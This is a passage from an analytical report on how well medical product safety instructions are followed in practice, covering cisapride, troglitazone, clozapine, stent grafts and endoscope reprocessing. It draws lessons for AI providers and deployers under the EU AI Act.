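*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared the year before this action with the year after. It used the records of two managed care organisations (a type of private health insurer) and of one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. There were 24,840 patients on cisapride in the first year and 22,459 in the second. The share of patients with a contraindication fell by about two percentage points at each site, and in the Medicaid programme it was still 58 percent after the action. New patients are a fairer test of the warning, because doctors may hesitate to stop a drug that a patient already takes, but the reductions among new patients were also minor.

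Another team got a more favourable result. *Impact of cisapride label changes on codispensing of contraindicated medications* (Guo, Curkendall and colleagues, 2003) followed 38,757 managed care patients from July 1993 to December 1998. The share of cisapride supplies that overlapped with a supply of a contraindicated drug fell by about one percentage point after June 1998. An earlier analysis of the same patients, *Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* (Guo, Jones and colleagues, 2000), put the relative fall at 30 percent. One member of the team worked for Janssen, which made cisapride.

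| Study | What the researchers counted | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smalley and colleagues, first insurer | Patients with any contraindication | 2 (from 26 to 24) | 8% |
| Second insurer | The same | 2 (from 30 to 28) | 7% |
| Medicaid | The same | 2 (from 60 to 58) | 3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Supplies of cisapride that overlapped with a contraindicated drug | About 1 | 30% |

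The results differ mainly because the two teams counted different things. If a patient collected cisapride four times and took erythromycin during one of those supplies, Smalley and colleagues would count one contraindicated patient out of one, while Guo and colleagues would count one overlap out of four. This explains only part of the gap. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that the 38,757 patients had 4,414 overlapping prescriptions. Even if each overlap belonged to a different patient, only 11 percent of patients would have had one, far below the 26 to 60 percent that Smalley and colleagues found. Much of the remaining gap is probably because Smalley and colleagues also counted illnesses, and Guo and colleagues did not.

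The low starting point also makes the fall look larger. A drop of one percentage point from about 3.4 percent is a relative fall of roughly 30 percent, while a drop of two points from 60 percent is a relative fall of only about 3 percent. The estimated effect also depends on the statistical model. For a label change in October 1995, the earlier analysis by Guo and colleagues found a 15 percent fall, but their later one found no significant effect. Overlaps had been declining slowly since 1994, which makes it hard to separate the effect of one letter from the trend. On the most favourable figure, about seven in ten of the dangerous overlaps continued.

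Guo and colleagues found that the same doctor had prescribed both drugs in only 51 percent of the overlaps. In the rest, the two doctors may not have known about each other's prescriptions, so many doctors could have read the letter, agreed with it and still put a patient at risk. The same pharmacy had supplied both drugs in 97 percent of cases, so the pharmacist was usually in a better position to notice the conflict. Pharmacy software can flag such pairs on screen, though these alerts have their own problems. An AI provider likewise has to consider who is in a position to notice an error.

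Early in 2000 the FDA went further and told doctors to record the heart's electrical activity before prescribing cisapride to any patient (Gottlieb, 2000, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*). The drug left the US market that year, after reports of at least 80 deaths. Withdrawing a drug eliminates the hazard, and elimination is the remedy that Article 9(5) of the AI Act puts first.

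### Troglitazone and repeated liver tests

A contraindication requires one decision, made while the doctor is already thinking about the drug, whereas a monitoring duty requires somebody to act again every month, usually while the patient feels well. The diabetes drug troglitazone could destroy the liver, so its label required repeated blood tests for liver enzymes, which can detect the damage early.

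*More Evidence that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Regulatory Actions Fail* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2001) describes a study in the medical journal JAMA that compared four periods between April 1997 and September 1999. The label required no tests in the first period. Later revisions, each accompanied by a letter to doctors, required six tests in the first year of treatment, then eight, then twelve.

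Testing before the first dose rose from 15 percent of patients to 44.6 percent, so the letters reached some doctors. But in the final period, only 33.4 percent of patients had a test after one month of treatment, and only 13 percent had one after five months of continuous use. Fewer than 5 percent had every test the label required.

This is partly because omissions add up across tests. If doctors ordered each of twelve tests 95 percent of the time, and one omission did not make another more likely, only 54 percent of patients would get the full set. For 90 percent of patients to get it, doctors would have to order each test more than 99 percent of the time. Requiring more tests therefore makes full compliance less likely unless something else changes, such as who sends the reminder. Similarly, a recruiter who fills thirty vacancies a year has to remember thirty times to follow the rule about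 reading twenty rejected CVs.

One veterans' hospital had a similar record. Lindsey, Graham and McMurphy (2003), in *A Retrospective Review of Thiazolidinediones with Development of a Troglitazone Conversion Protocol*, found that 40 percent of its troglitazone patients had a test before treatment and 6 percent had full continuing monitoring. For rosiglitazone, a later drug of the same class, the figures were 71 and 54 percent. Troglitazone's danger was widely known by then, which may have made doctors more careful with its successor. Reminders can also improve monitoring. AHRQ's *Physician, patient, and pharmacy outreach reminders can improve recommended laboratory monitoring* reports gains for a group of medicines that includes this class.

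Reported liver failure fell from 8.3 cases per 100,000 person-years of troglitazone use in the drug's first year on the market to 2.7 in its third. Monitoring is unlikely to explain much of the drop, because so few patients were fully tested. Heavy press coverage may have led doctors to choose patients more carefully, or people may have reported fewer cases as attention to the danger faded. The drug left the US market in March 2000.

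### Warnings that did change prescribing

Doctors respond more readily to warnings that give them a reason to use less of a drug than to warnings about monitoring. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of public health advisories, which found that they often reduced the use of a drug but increased monitoring only briefly. However, *Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour* (Georgi, Tesch and colleagues, 2020) cites three systematic reviews and notes that many of the studies in them contradict one another.

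Montelukast, an asthma drug, received a boxed warning in March 2020 because of reports of depression and suicidal thoughts. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) tracked its use in monthly groups of roughly 600,000 to 750,000 insured Americans with asthma. The number of patients starting the drug fell immediately by nearly 30 percent and stayed down for two years, while the number taking it fell by only about 5 percent over that period. The pandemic began in the same month as the warning but probably does not explain the drop, because the use of comparable asthma medicines kept rising.

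Patients already on montelukast may have stayed on it because it was working for them or because nobody had told them about the warning. AI deployers may behave similarly. An employer can take a newly discovered weakness into account when choosing a CV tool, but after two years of use it has already built its hiring around the tool.

Georgi and colleagues examined 184,134 first antibiotic prescriptions for chest and sinus infections in the German state of Saxony. After a 2008 letter warned of liver and skin damage from moxifloxacin, the drug's share of prescriptions for pneumonia fell from 28.8 to 12.6 percent. Many doctors switched to levofloxacin, a closely related antibiotic. Its share rose from 10.7 to 16.2 percent until a 2012 letter warned about that drug too. A 2009 letter told doctors to use moxifloxacin only when other antibiotics were unsuitable. It had no detectable effect, perhaps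 because it came so soon after the first letter.

The letters were also poor at discouraging doctors from prescribing to particular groups of patients. The 2009 and 2012 letters listed heart rhythm disturbances as a side effect, yet Georgi and colleagues found no significant change in the intended direction for patients who already had them. They recommend that warnings name suitable alternatives, since some of the switching went against national guidelines. An AI provider that tells deployers "do not rely on the ranking for applicants with career gaps" would likewise need to explain how to assess those applicants.

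A warning can also reduce a drug's use more than its risks justify. In 2008 the FDA issued an advisory about suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour in people taking varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019) found that within a year its use fell by 68.7 percent in the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the public health service for military veterans, and by 38 percent in Medicaid. The VHA had added its own warnings and required doctors to assess a patient's suicide risk before prescribing, which probably explains the larger fall. A large trial later found no significant increase in psychiatric harm, and the FDA removed the drug's boxed warning in December 2016.

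Desai and colleagues estimate that about 20,500 veterans failed to quit smoking as a result and that 454 may have died. The figures are rough because they depend on the assumption that use would have stayed at its 2008 level, and on death rates from other groups of patients. Still, this is the kind of overcorrection that Laux and Ruschemeier fear from pressure to resist an AI system's outputs.

### Who pays when doctors follow the warning

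Whether an organisation acts on an instruction can depend on money. Doctors treat anaemia caused by kidney failure or chemotherapy with erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs), which prompt the body to make red blood cells. In March 2007 the FDA added a boxed warning about deaths and blood clots to ESA labels, and told doctors of dialysis patients to use the lowest dose that would avoid a transfusion.

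Thamer, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients*, compared the thirty months before and after the warning. The average dose was 7 percent lower afterward, but they found no significant change at the time of the warning. Non-profit clinics immediately cut the average weekly dose by about 2,500 units, from roughly 13,500. For-profit clinics, which treated about four in five patients, made no significant change. Medicare, the public insurer that covers most dialysis patients, paid for each dose, and ESAs brought in about 22 percent of clinics' income.

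Factors other than profit also affected doses. One large for-profit chain cut its doses, while the largest non-profit chain, which had been giving less than the other chains, raised them. But the overall pattern is a problem for any provider that relies on deployers to act against their own interest. An employer that buys a CV tool to save recruiters' time loses some of that time whenever it follows the rule about rejected CVs.

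Doctors in the veterans' system earned nothing extra from prescribing ESAs. Hoque and colleagues found that among the system's cancer patients with anaemia from chemotherapy, use of one ESA fell from 22 percent in 2005 to 1 percent by 2012, and use of another fell from 11 to 1 percent. Use was already declining before the boxed warning, which coincided with further drops of about 4 and 3 percentage points, respectively.

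In 2010 the FDA began requiring cancer patients to acknowledge the risks and give their consent. ESA use among veterans with cancer was already negligible by then, so the requirement cannot have caused the decline that distinguished cancer care from dialysis. It may have influenced which patients were given the drugs, since those who still received them after 2010 were more severely anaemic when they started.

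Hoque and colleagues found no fall in blood clots or deaths after either measure, but this is limited evidence against the warnings. Earlier trials had put the risk of clots at 7.5 percent with ESAs and 4.9 percent without. If about a fifth of patients stopped receiving ESAs, the overall clot rate would fall by only about half a percentage point, which is easy to miss among people who are already very ill.

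### Supplying a drug only after a blood test

For some medicines, the FDA requires a restricted programme, called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), instead of relying on the label. The best-known example was for clozapine, an antipsychotic for people with schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped. Clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, a large drop in the white blood cells that fight infection. From 1989, doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol in a programme. Later, doctors reported each patient's blood count to a central system, and pharmacies needed the system's authorisation to supply the drug. Patients needed a blood test every week for the first six months.

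This is a hard stop, and it covers the kind of tests that troglitazone's label relied on people to remember. Its effect on health is difficult to measure. *Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis*, a review of the condition now called severe neutropenia, cites US rates of 0.38 percent over five years under the manufacturer's registry and 0.8 percent after one year in an earlier study. One US review credited the registry with the lower rate. But enrolment had been compulsory since the drug's approval, so patients in the earlier study may have been under the same rule. If so, the comparison shows little about the effect of the hard stop.

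The strength of such a programme depends on the proof it demands. Bosentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, can damage the liver. Its programme relied on doctors to declare that they had checked the patient's liver before treatment, and on patients to declare that they were having monthly tests. Blanchette, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Adherence to risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS) requirements*, looked for liver tests in the insurance claims of 742 patients. They found one before the first supply for 70.5 percent. Among patients who received the drug at least twelve times, they found a recent test for only 53 to 64 percent at any given supply. A reminder letter in 2006 made no visible difference.

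Claims data miss tests that a free clinic or the manufacturer paid for, so the true rates were probably higher. Even so, many patients seem to have received a drug under one of the strictest programmes in the country without the test that justified it. A CV tool that releases the shortlist when the recruiter ticks "I have read twenty rejected CVs" would have the same weakness, because the recruiter could tick the box without reading them. Clozapine's programme required a laboratory result, which is hard to produce without drawing blood, but there is no equivalent for a recruiter's judgement.

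### Why the FDA ended the clozapine programme

The rule against dispensing clozapine without a blood test was less strict in practice than on paper. In a briefing for its advisers, the FDA (2024) acknowledged that the programme had not worked as intended for nine years. In 2015 the manufacturers merged six registries into one, which caused website faults, data transfer problems and long telephone waits. A new administrator took over in 2021 and had to build another system for an already very large programme, which eventually covered more than 35,000 prescribers, 27,000 pharmacies and 149,000 patients.

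The FDA chose not to enforce some of the rules because strict enforcement would have cut off people who needed clozapine. In a correction to the briefing, the FDA (2024) reported that 64,208 patients had obtained the drug through exceptions that let pharmacies dispense it even when the patient's file did not meet every condition. A safeguard that blocks a vital treatment whenever a form is missing will need exceptions, and each exception weakens it.

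Surveys in the same correction suggest that the programme taught patients the procedure better than the reason for it. In the 2024 survey, 97 percent knew that they needed regular blood tests during treatment, but only 61 percent knew that the loss of white cells could lead to serious infection and death. Prescribers did better, and 93 percent of their answers about the risk were correct.

In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 against the programme's requirements. Psychiatric News' *FDA Panel Votes 14-1 Against Clozapine* (2024) quotes one of them, the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, who hoped for better ways to support monitoring without "a punitive and technocratic approach". According to the FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025), from 24 February 2025 the agency no longer expected anyone to take part. The programme formally ended on 13 June.

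The FDA (2025) found that the risk is greatest in the first months of treatment and never reaches zero, and it still recommends the same blood tests. It said it removed the stop mainly because doctors understand the risk much better than in 1989, and because patients and carers had reported that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug. It judged that the label and a new guide for patients would be sufficient.

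Clozapine monitoring in the United States therefore depends on a written instruction again, as troglitazone monitoring did. The clozapine instruction is more likely to work, because psychiatrists have had more than thirty years to make the tests routine, and hospitals and professional bodies have included them in training and guidelines. The programme may have helped create those habits, in which case they could weaken without it.

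Other countries still restrict the supply of clozapine. In Britain, only pharmacies registered with a mandatory monitoring service may supply the drug, according to *ACKR1/Duffy‐null genotype testing for clozapine*. Some specialists think such rules do more harm than good. In a January 2025 statement, *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, a European task force describes lifelong tests as a significant barrier to starting treatment and notes that only a minority of the patients who could benefit from clozapine receive it.

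de Leon, Kikuchi and Yasui‐Furukori (2026), in *Relaxation of Japan's clozapine monitoring system is urgently needed*, put numbers on the cost. They estimate that 10,000 additional prescriptions in Japan could prevent up to 400 suicides and cause one death from the loss of white cells. They are arguing for a change in the rules, and 400 is their upper limit. But if the true number were only a tenth of that, looser monitoring would still prevent forty deaths for each one it caused.

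## Stent grafts: surgeons who depart from the instructions

Some doctors who gave cisapride to the wrong patients did not know the patient was taking the other drug. But a surgeon who implants a stent graft can check a scan of the patient's artery against the manufacturer's limits before operating. Many surgeons still operate outside those limits, though they usually have the time and skill to do otherwise.

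### What the limits are for

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the aorta, the body's main artery, where it passes through the abdomen. If it bursts, up to 90 percent of patients die. In open repair, a surgeon cuts into the abdomen and replaces the weak section with a fabric tube. In endovascular repair, the surgeon pushes a folded stent graft, a fabric tube on a metal frame, up through an artery in the groin. The tube opens inside the aneurysm and grips healthy artery above and below it, so blood no longer presses on the bulge. The British Health Research Authority's *The UK Complex Aneurysm Study (UK-COMPASS)* explains that endovascular methods cause fewer operative deaths than open repair but lead to more procedures in later years.

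The upper end of the graft grips the neck, the healthy stretch of aorta just above the bulge. If the neck is too short, too wide or too sharply bent, blood can leak past the graft, and the aneurysm can grow and burst. Manufacturers therefore put numerical limits in the instructions for use. *Long-term outcomes of endovascular aneurysm repair according to instructions for use* (Hahl, Protto and colleagues, 2022) lists the limits for three common grafts.

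| Neck measurement | Zenith | Endurant | Excluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | At least 15 mm | At least 10 mm | At least 15 mm |
| Diameter | 18–32 mm | 19–32 mm | 19–29 mm |
| Angle | Under 60° | Up to 60° | Up to 60° |

A patient with a 12 mm neck is within the limits for Endurant but not for the other two grafts, so a surgeon can sometimes comply with the instructions by choosing a different one.

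Ramirez, Govsyeyev and colleagues (2023) report in *Proximal Instructions for Use Violations in Elective Endovascular Aneurysm Repair* that manufacturers based these limits on engineering tests and early trials. The large trials that established the method admitted only patients who met the limits, so they provide no evidence about other patients. A 15 mm limit shows roughly where the testing stopped, and a graft in a 14 mm neck may work almost as well.

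### Ten thousand scans

*Predictors of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Sac Enlargement After Endovascular Repair* (Schanzer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known study of compliance. It used a database of scans of 10,228 American patients from 1999 to 2008. Only 42 percent had arteries that met the most conservative instructions for stent grafts on the market, and 69 percent met the most liberal. Five years after the operation, the aneurysm had grown by more than 5 mm in 41 percent of patients.

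The database did not record which graft each patient had received, so nobody can calculate the true compliance rate. About 31 percent of patients were outside even the most liberal limits. Another 27 percent met the most liberal limits but not the most conservative, so they may or may not have met the limits for their own graft. The 41 percent figure is not the rate of growth among patients treated outside the instructions, because it covers all patients, including those who met every limit. However, wide and sharply bent necks did predict growth. The study included only patients who had a scan after the operation, and doctors may have been more likely to scan those they were worried about.

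One Norwegian hospital applied the instructions strictly. Unsgård, Altreuther and colleagues (2019), in *Five-year results of endovascular aortic repair used according to instructions for use*, found growth after five years in 9 of the hospital's 123 stent-graft patients, or 7.3 percent. Among the 89 who had a five-year scan, the figure was 10.1 percent. Both figures are far below the 41 percent in Schanzer and colleagues' study, though that study covered many types of graft and the hospital used only one.

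The hospital gave open surgery to patients outside the limits who were fit enough for it. About 28 percent of the stent-graft patients and 24 percent of the open-surgery patients died within five years, so the policy did not obviously lead to more deaths. But the hospital did not routinely follow up patients who were unsuitable for both treatments, and strict compliance could harm those patients most.

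### Results inside and outside the limits

Later studies compared patients treated within the limits for their own graft with patients treated outside them. Ramirez and colleagues examined 5,488 planned operations in an American registry. *The association between device instructions for use adherence and outcomes* (De Guerre, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2022) covers 15,448 operations from the same registry, in partly overlapping years. The newest meta-analysis, *Endurant Stents in Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* (Loufopoulos, Nana and colleagues, 2025), covers one graft and compares the two groups in some of its studies. The table gives the figure for patients outside the limits first.

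| Study | Share outside | Leaks at the upper end | Repeat procedures | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramirez and colleagues | 23% | 2% v 1% during follow-up | 7% v 5% within two years | 97% v 97% at two years |
| De Guerre and colleagues | 22% | 4.8% v 2.5% at the end of the operation | 4.4% v 3.2% within one year | 84.0% v 86.7% at five years |
| Loufopoulos and colleagues | 25% | Too few data | 16.2% v 14.8% within five years | 67.3% v 68.9% at five years |

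The two registry studies found more leaks and repeat procedures among patients treated outside the limits. De Guerre and colleagues also found more deaths around the time of the operation (1.2 against 0.6 percent), but the difference in later survival was no longer significant after they adjusted for other differences between the patients. Loufopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in survival or repeat procedures. At ten years, 77.5 percent of patients inside the limits and 53.8 percent of those outside had avoided another procedure, but this gap is uncertain because fewer patients were still under observation by then.

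An earlier meta-analysis reached a different result on survival. *Prognosis review and time-to-event data meta-analysis of endovascular aneurysm repair* (Juszczak, Nasr and colleagues, 2020) pooled 17 studies with 4,498 patients, 40 percent of them outside the limits. Patients outside the limits had a 20 percent higher rate of death from any cause, but no significant increase in leaks, repeat procedures or deaths from the aneurysm. If the grafts had caused the extra deaths, deaths from the aneurysm should have risen too. But the estimates for leaks and aneurysm deaths were too imprecise to rule out large harm.

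Survival is also an insensitive measure of whether a graft works. Of all the patients in Loufopoulos and colleagues' meta-analysis, about 28 percent died within five years, but only 2.3 percent died because of the aneurysm. If operating outside the limits doubled aneurysm deaths, five-year survival would fall by only about two percentage points, which a study of a few hundred patients would probably miss.

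Many studies also stop too early. Hahl and colleagues followed 258 Finnish patients for a median of more than six years. The aneurysm burst in 8 of the 114 patients outside the limits and 2 of the 144 inside them. The eight ruptures outside the limits happened between three and ten years after the operation, too late for a two-year study to detect. Ten ruptures at one hospital are too few to be conclusive, but they are a reason not to be reassured when a study finds no difference at two years.

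### Why the comparison misleads

Patients outside the limits differ from those inside them in ways that affect survival. In the study by Ramirez and colleagues, they were slightly older, and their surgeons rated 18 percent of them unfit for open repair, compared with 14 percent of patients inside the limits. Because poor health affects both the choice of treatment and the chance of dying, it confounds the comparison and can make the treatment look more dangerous than it is.

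Comparing patients inside and outside the limits also does not show which treatment a surgeon should choose for a patient with a short neck, because the surgeon cannot change the neck. The options are a standard graft outside its limits, open repair, a fenestrated graft, or no operation. A fenestrated graft has openings for the branch arteries, so it can sit higher in the aorta.

The closest thing to a comparison of these choices is a study of every planned aneurysm repair in England over two years. In *Comparison of Open Surgery and Endovascular Techniques*, Vallabhaneni, Patel and colleagues (2024) studied patients whose arteries were outside the limits for a standard graft. Surgeons had used one anyway in 35.6 percent of these cases.

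| Treatment | Died around the time of the operation | Died within 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Standard graft outside its limits | 1.2% | 25.2% |
| Fenestrated graft | 2.2% | 27.6% |
| Open repair | 4.5% | 14.2% |

In *Mortality 30-days and 3-5 years after Endo Repair* (Vallabhaneni, 2024), the lead investigator attributes the later gap mainly to surgeons reserving open repair for healthier patients, and says that the statistical adjustment did not fully correct for this. That would help explain why these figures seem to favour open repair for anyone who expects to live more than a year or two. Only about 1.3 percent of patients died because of the aneurysm, whichever treatment they received, so failing grafts cannot explain a gap of eleven percentage points. However, among 26 patients who received a standard graft in a neck shorter than 5 mm, survival was poor and the grafts failed more often.

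A randomised trial would remove the confounding, but Vascular News' *UK-COMPASS maps out complex aneurysm treatment in England, points to possible overtreatment* reports that the investigators considered one impossible. Too many surgeons already believed fenestrated grafts were better, and Vallabhaneni called the use of standard grafts outside their limits "quite rampant".

### Ignored limits or sound judgement

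One interpretation is that expert surgeons are ignoring safety limits. Schanzer took roughly this view in Endovascular Today's *Aortic Aneurysm Sac Enlargement After EVAR* (2013). He wrote that operating outside the instructions raises the risk of late aneurysm growth, and he called for grafts that suit more difficult arteries. Cook Medical, which makes the Zenith graft, sponsored the supplement in which the article appeared, and Schanzer consulted for the company. European guidelines now advise against operating outside the instructions except in emergencies, according to Endovascular Today's *Highlights from the ESVS 2024 Clinical Practice Guidelines*.

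Many surgeons believe instead that the instructions are too narrow for their patients' needs. Iner, Yurekli and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the EVAR Pool with Non-IFU Patients*, defend this view with results from 248 patients in Turkey, where fenestrated grafts are expensive and hard to get. Leaks occurred in 24.1 percent of patients outside the instructions' limits and 7.3 percent of those inside, with no significant difference in survival. The surgeons expected trouble with the patients outside the limits, so they scheduled earlier and more frequent scans for them. That is a good sign that they departed from the instructions deliberately and knew the risks, although more frequent scans also detect more leaks.

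The case for departing from the instructions is clearest in an emergency, when survival matters more than avoiding a second operation. *Impact of Preoperative Image Sharing and Anatomical Suitability on EVAR Outcomes* (Hashimoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) describes 31 patients in Japan whose aneurysms had already burst. The surgeons operated outside the limits in the instructions when they judged that a graft offered the best chance of survival. Seven of the 11 patients outside the limits later needed another procedure, compared with 2 of the 20 inside, but 9 of the 11 were alive after a month.

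This defence does not cover most planned operations. Among Ramirez and colleagues' patients outside the limits, surgeons rated only 18 percent as unfit for open repair, so about four in five apparently had an alternative. Some may have preferred a lower risk of dying now to a higher risk of another procedure later. That is a reasonable choice if the surgeon has explained it, but the registry does not show whether surgeons did.

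### Instructions that leave out the difficult cases

About a third of abdominal aortic aneurysms have a short neck or another awkward feature, according to *A risk-adjusted and anatomically stratified cohort comparison study*, the published plan for the English study. Instructions that exclude many of these patients leave surgeons without guidance where they most need it. In Ramirez and colleagues' data, women were more likely than men to receive a graft outside its limits (34 percent compared with 20 percent).

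An AI provider can easily create the same problem. Suppose the provider of the CV-ranking tool has tested it on vacancies with up to 300 applicants and instructs employers not to use it for larger ones. An employer that bought the tool because some of its vacancies attract 2,000 applicants will probably use it for those too. Testing the tool on larger vacancies would improve compliance more than a sterner warning would. Blocking larger vacancies in software would be stricter, but an employer could get round the block by splitting the applicants into batches of 300.

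Providers should also explain how much each limit matters. In Hahl and colleagues' study, surgeons most often broke the limit on calcium deposits in the neck, and doing so had no significant link to any of the harms measured. A neck that was too short was strongly linked to leaks, ruptures and deaths from the aneurysm. The evidence on sharp bends is mixed. Hahl and colleagues found more ruptures, while the review *Long-term results of outside "instructions for use" EVAR* (2017) found results similar to those inside the limits. If a manual presents every limit as equally important, users who break one without consequences may stop taking the others seriously.

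The instructions could also set out what to do when a user goes beyond a limit, much as the Turkish surgeons added scans. The CV tool's provider might require recruiters to read sixty rejected CVs instead of twenty when a vacancy has more than 300 applicants. This would at least give an employer that is going to exceed the limit anyway a safer way to do so, although some providers will worry that it looks like permission.

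A provider can revise its limits only if it knows how people use the product, and the stent-graft records were poor. Ramirez and colleagues had to work out each graft's manufacturer from its dimensions, and they could not check the limits for the arteries below the aneurysm because hospitals had often left out those arteries' measurements. Hashimoto and colleagues classified their own hospital's patients as inside or outside the limits only later, for the study.

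Software can keep better records. A CV tool can count applicants and log every vacancy that attracts more than 300. But the provider needs to see the log, and the employer has a reason not to share it. Reporting a departure from the instructions may mean admitting a breach of Article 26(1), whereas a surgeon can defend a departure as clinical judgement. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short if the harm appears years later, as a ruptured aneurysm can.

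## Endoscope cleaning: instructions that staff could not follow

Hospital staff who clean endoscopes often cannot follow the instructions, whereas surgeons who place a stent graft outside its limits usually know the instructions and have a reason for departing from them. The cleaning manuals are so long and awkward that many users could not complete the procedure in tests ordered by the FDA. Some endoscopes also stayed contaminated after staff had followed every instruction.

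### The steps between two patients

An endoscope is a flexible tube with a camera that a doctor passes into the body, often through the mouth. Narrow channels inside it carry air, water, suction and small instruments. Hospitals reuse most endoscopes, and few can withstand steam sterilisation, so staff must clean and disinfect each one between patients, which hospitals call reprocessing.

Cleaning an endoscope starts beside the patient, where someone wipes the outside and flushes the channels before the dirt dries. In another room, a technician checks for leaks, washes the endoscope in detergent, and brushes and flushes its channels. A machine then usually does the high-level disinfection, which kills nearly all microbes, though some bacterial spores can survive. Finally, the technician flushes the channels with alcohol, dries them with forced air and hangs the endoscope up.

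*Rigid Protocols for Flexible Endoscope Reprocessing*, from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, counts 75 to 100 steps in reprocessing an endoscope. A technician who did each of 100 steps correctly 99 percent of the time would get the whole sequence right for only about 37 endoscopes in 100.

The manual's writer cannot just cut steps, because disinfectant works poorly through dirt, and damp channels let bacteria form biofilm, a slimy layer that protects them. The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, warns in *Quick Safety Issue 11* that any slight deviation from the steps can let microorganisms survive.

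Technicians also have to combine several sets of instructions, because the disinfecting machine and the disinfectant each come with their own, and different endoscopes need different steps. A hospital review, the Office of Evidence Based Practice's *Specific Care Question*, repeats FDA advice to make sure that these instructions do not contradict one another. An employer that buys AI tools from several providers could face the same task, with no single provider responsible for checking that the instructions are compatible.

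### One endoscope in sixty-nine

In 2010, Cori Ofstead and her colleagues published the best-known study of what technicians do in practice. They collected data from five American sites between October 2008 and April 2009. Managers at every site said they had written policies, but the researchers also sent observers to record each step. Staff did everything the guidelines required for only 1 of the 69 endoscopes they cleaned by hand (1.4 percent). When a machine did the cleaning as well as the disinfection, the figure was 75.4 percent.

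The manual work varied greatly, according to a press release that NS Medical Devices published about the study. Brushing took from 10 seconds to two and a half minutes, and flushing with detergent took from 18 seconds to two minutes and 45 seconds. Observers recorded the alcohol flush for 39.5 percent of endoscopes and forced-air drying for 81.5 percent. Flushing times were consistent only at sites with an automatic irrigator.

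The machine raised compliance partly because it left staff fewer steps to miss. It washed the channels the same way every time, however busy the technician was. Staff still had to do the first cleaning beside the patient, which may explain some of the remaining failures.

But higher compliance did not prove that the machine cleaned as well as a brush. *EVOTECH® endoscope cleaner and reprocessor (ECR) simulated-use and clinical-use evaluation* reports that two professional societies issued an alert in 2007 warning their members not to give up manual brushing until independent studies and clinical practice had confirmed the machine's capabilities. An AI provider that automates an oversight step needs the same kind of evidence, because software that picks the wrong twenty CVs will do so for every vacancy.

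### Why staff leave steps out

Most of the workers in Ofstead's study disliked some of the manual tasks. More than half had physical discomfort from the work, and 70 percent felt pressure to work quickly. A later survey covered 341 people who clean duodenoscopes, a type of endoscope that is particularly hard to clean. *Healthcare worker feedback on duodenoscope reprocessing workflow and ergonomics* reports that most of them felt pressure to work faster, and *Sterile Processing* reports that 74 percent had fatigue or discomfort from the work, most often in the lower back.

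Haste affects how clean endoscopes get as well as whether staff follow the instructions. *Novel technology for automated cleaning of flexible endoscopes* (Alfa, 2025) cites a Dutch study in which duodenoscopes were more likely to be contaminated after disinfection if staff had cleaned them by hand in five minutes or less. *Ensuring patient safety during cystocopy* found that staff at one hospital skipped brushing cystoscopes, which doctors use to examine the bladder, because they lacked time.

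Management decides many of these conditions. When an FDA advisory panel discussed duodenoscopes in 2019, some members blamed the treatment of the cleaning staff. Firth (2019), in *FDA Panel*, summarised their description of the staff as "bullied, low-wage workers with poor training and oversight". The manufacturer writes the manual but does not set wages or the number of endoscopes per shift.

People also skip steps that seem unnecessary. In Healthcare Purchasing News' *The full scope of reprocessing*, Shaun Sweeney of the supplier Cygnus Medical says that staff often omit the bedside flush because they know someone will soon soak and brush the endoscope anyway. *Cost minimization analysis of nasopharyngoscope reprocessing in community practice* reports a survey that fits this explanation, of Canadian physicians who examine the nose and throat with nasopharyngoscopes. All of them reported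 the disinfectant soak, but only 47 percent reported the enzyme cleaning before it, and 17 percent said their site followed every step.

*Reducing the Risk of Infection from Reprocessed Duodenoscopes* (Ferriter, 2019) records that the FDA's 2019 advisers considered cleaning the most important step. But people keep the soak when they skip other steps, because it looks like the step that kills the germs. A recruiter could make a similar mistake by not checking the CVs an AI rejected, because a manager will interview everyone on the shortlist. Instructions should therefore explain what each step catches that later steps miss.

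### Infections from duodenoscopes

Doctors in the United States use duodenoscopes in more than 500,000 procedures a year to treat blocked bile and pancreatic ducts. A small lever at the tip of the scope, called the elevator, steers instruments, and the crevices around it are hard to reach. Older models also had a cap permanently glued around the tip, which made the tip harder to clean.

In autumn 2013 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, told the FDA that duodenoscopes might be linked to infections with drug-resistant bacteria. According to the FDA's *Infections Associated with Reprocessed Duodenoscopes*, investigators confirmed that the infections occurred even though users had followed the manufacturers' instructions. Two patients died in an outbreak at a Los Angeles hospital in late 2014 and early 2015.

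In October 2015 the FDA ordered the three manufacturers, Olympus, Fujifilm and Pentax, to study their duodenoscopes in use. They had to find out whether the manuals and quick guides enabled users to follow the instructions, what percentage of duodenoscopes stayed contaminated after cleaning, and why (Mezher, 2015, *Duodenoscope Makers Called on to Study Reprocessing Procedures*). The FDA had already found the instructions "labor intensive and prone to human error".

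The orders required the manufacturers to test compliance and effectiveness separately. They ran human factors studies to learn whether users could follow the manuals, and they checked whether the cleaning worked by trying to grow bacteria from samples taken from duodenoscopes that were ready for the next patient. Progress was slow, and in March 2018 the FDA sent all three companies warning letters for failing to provide enough data.

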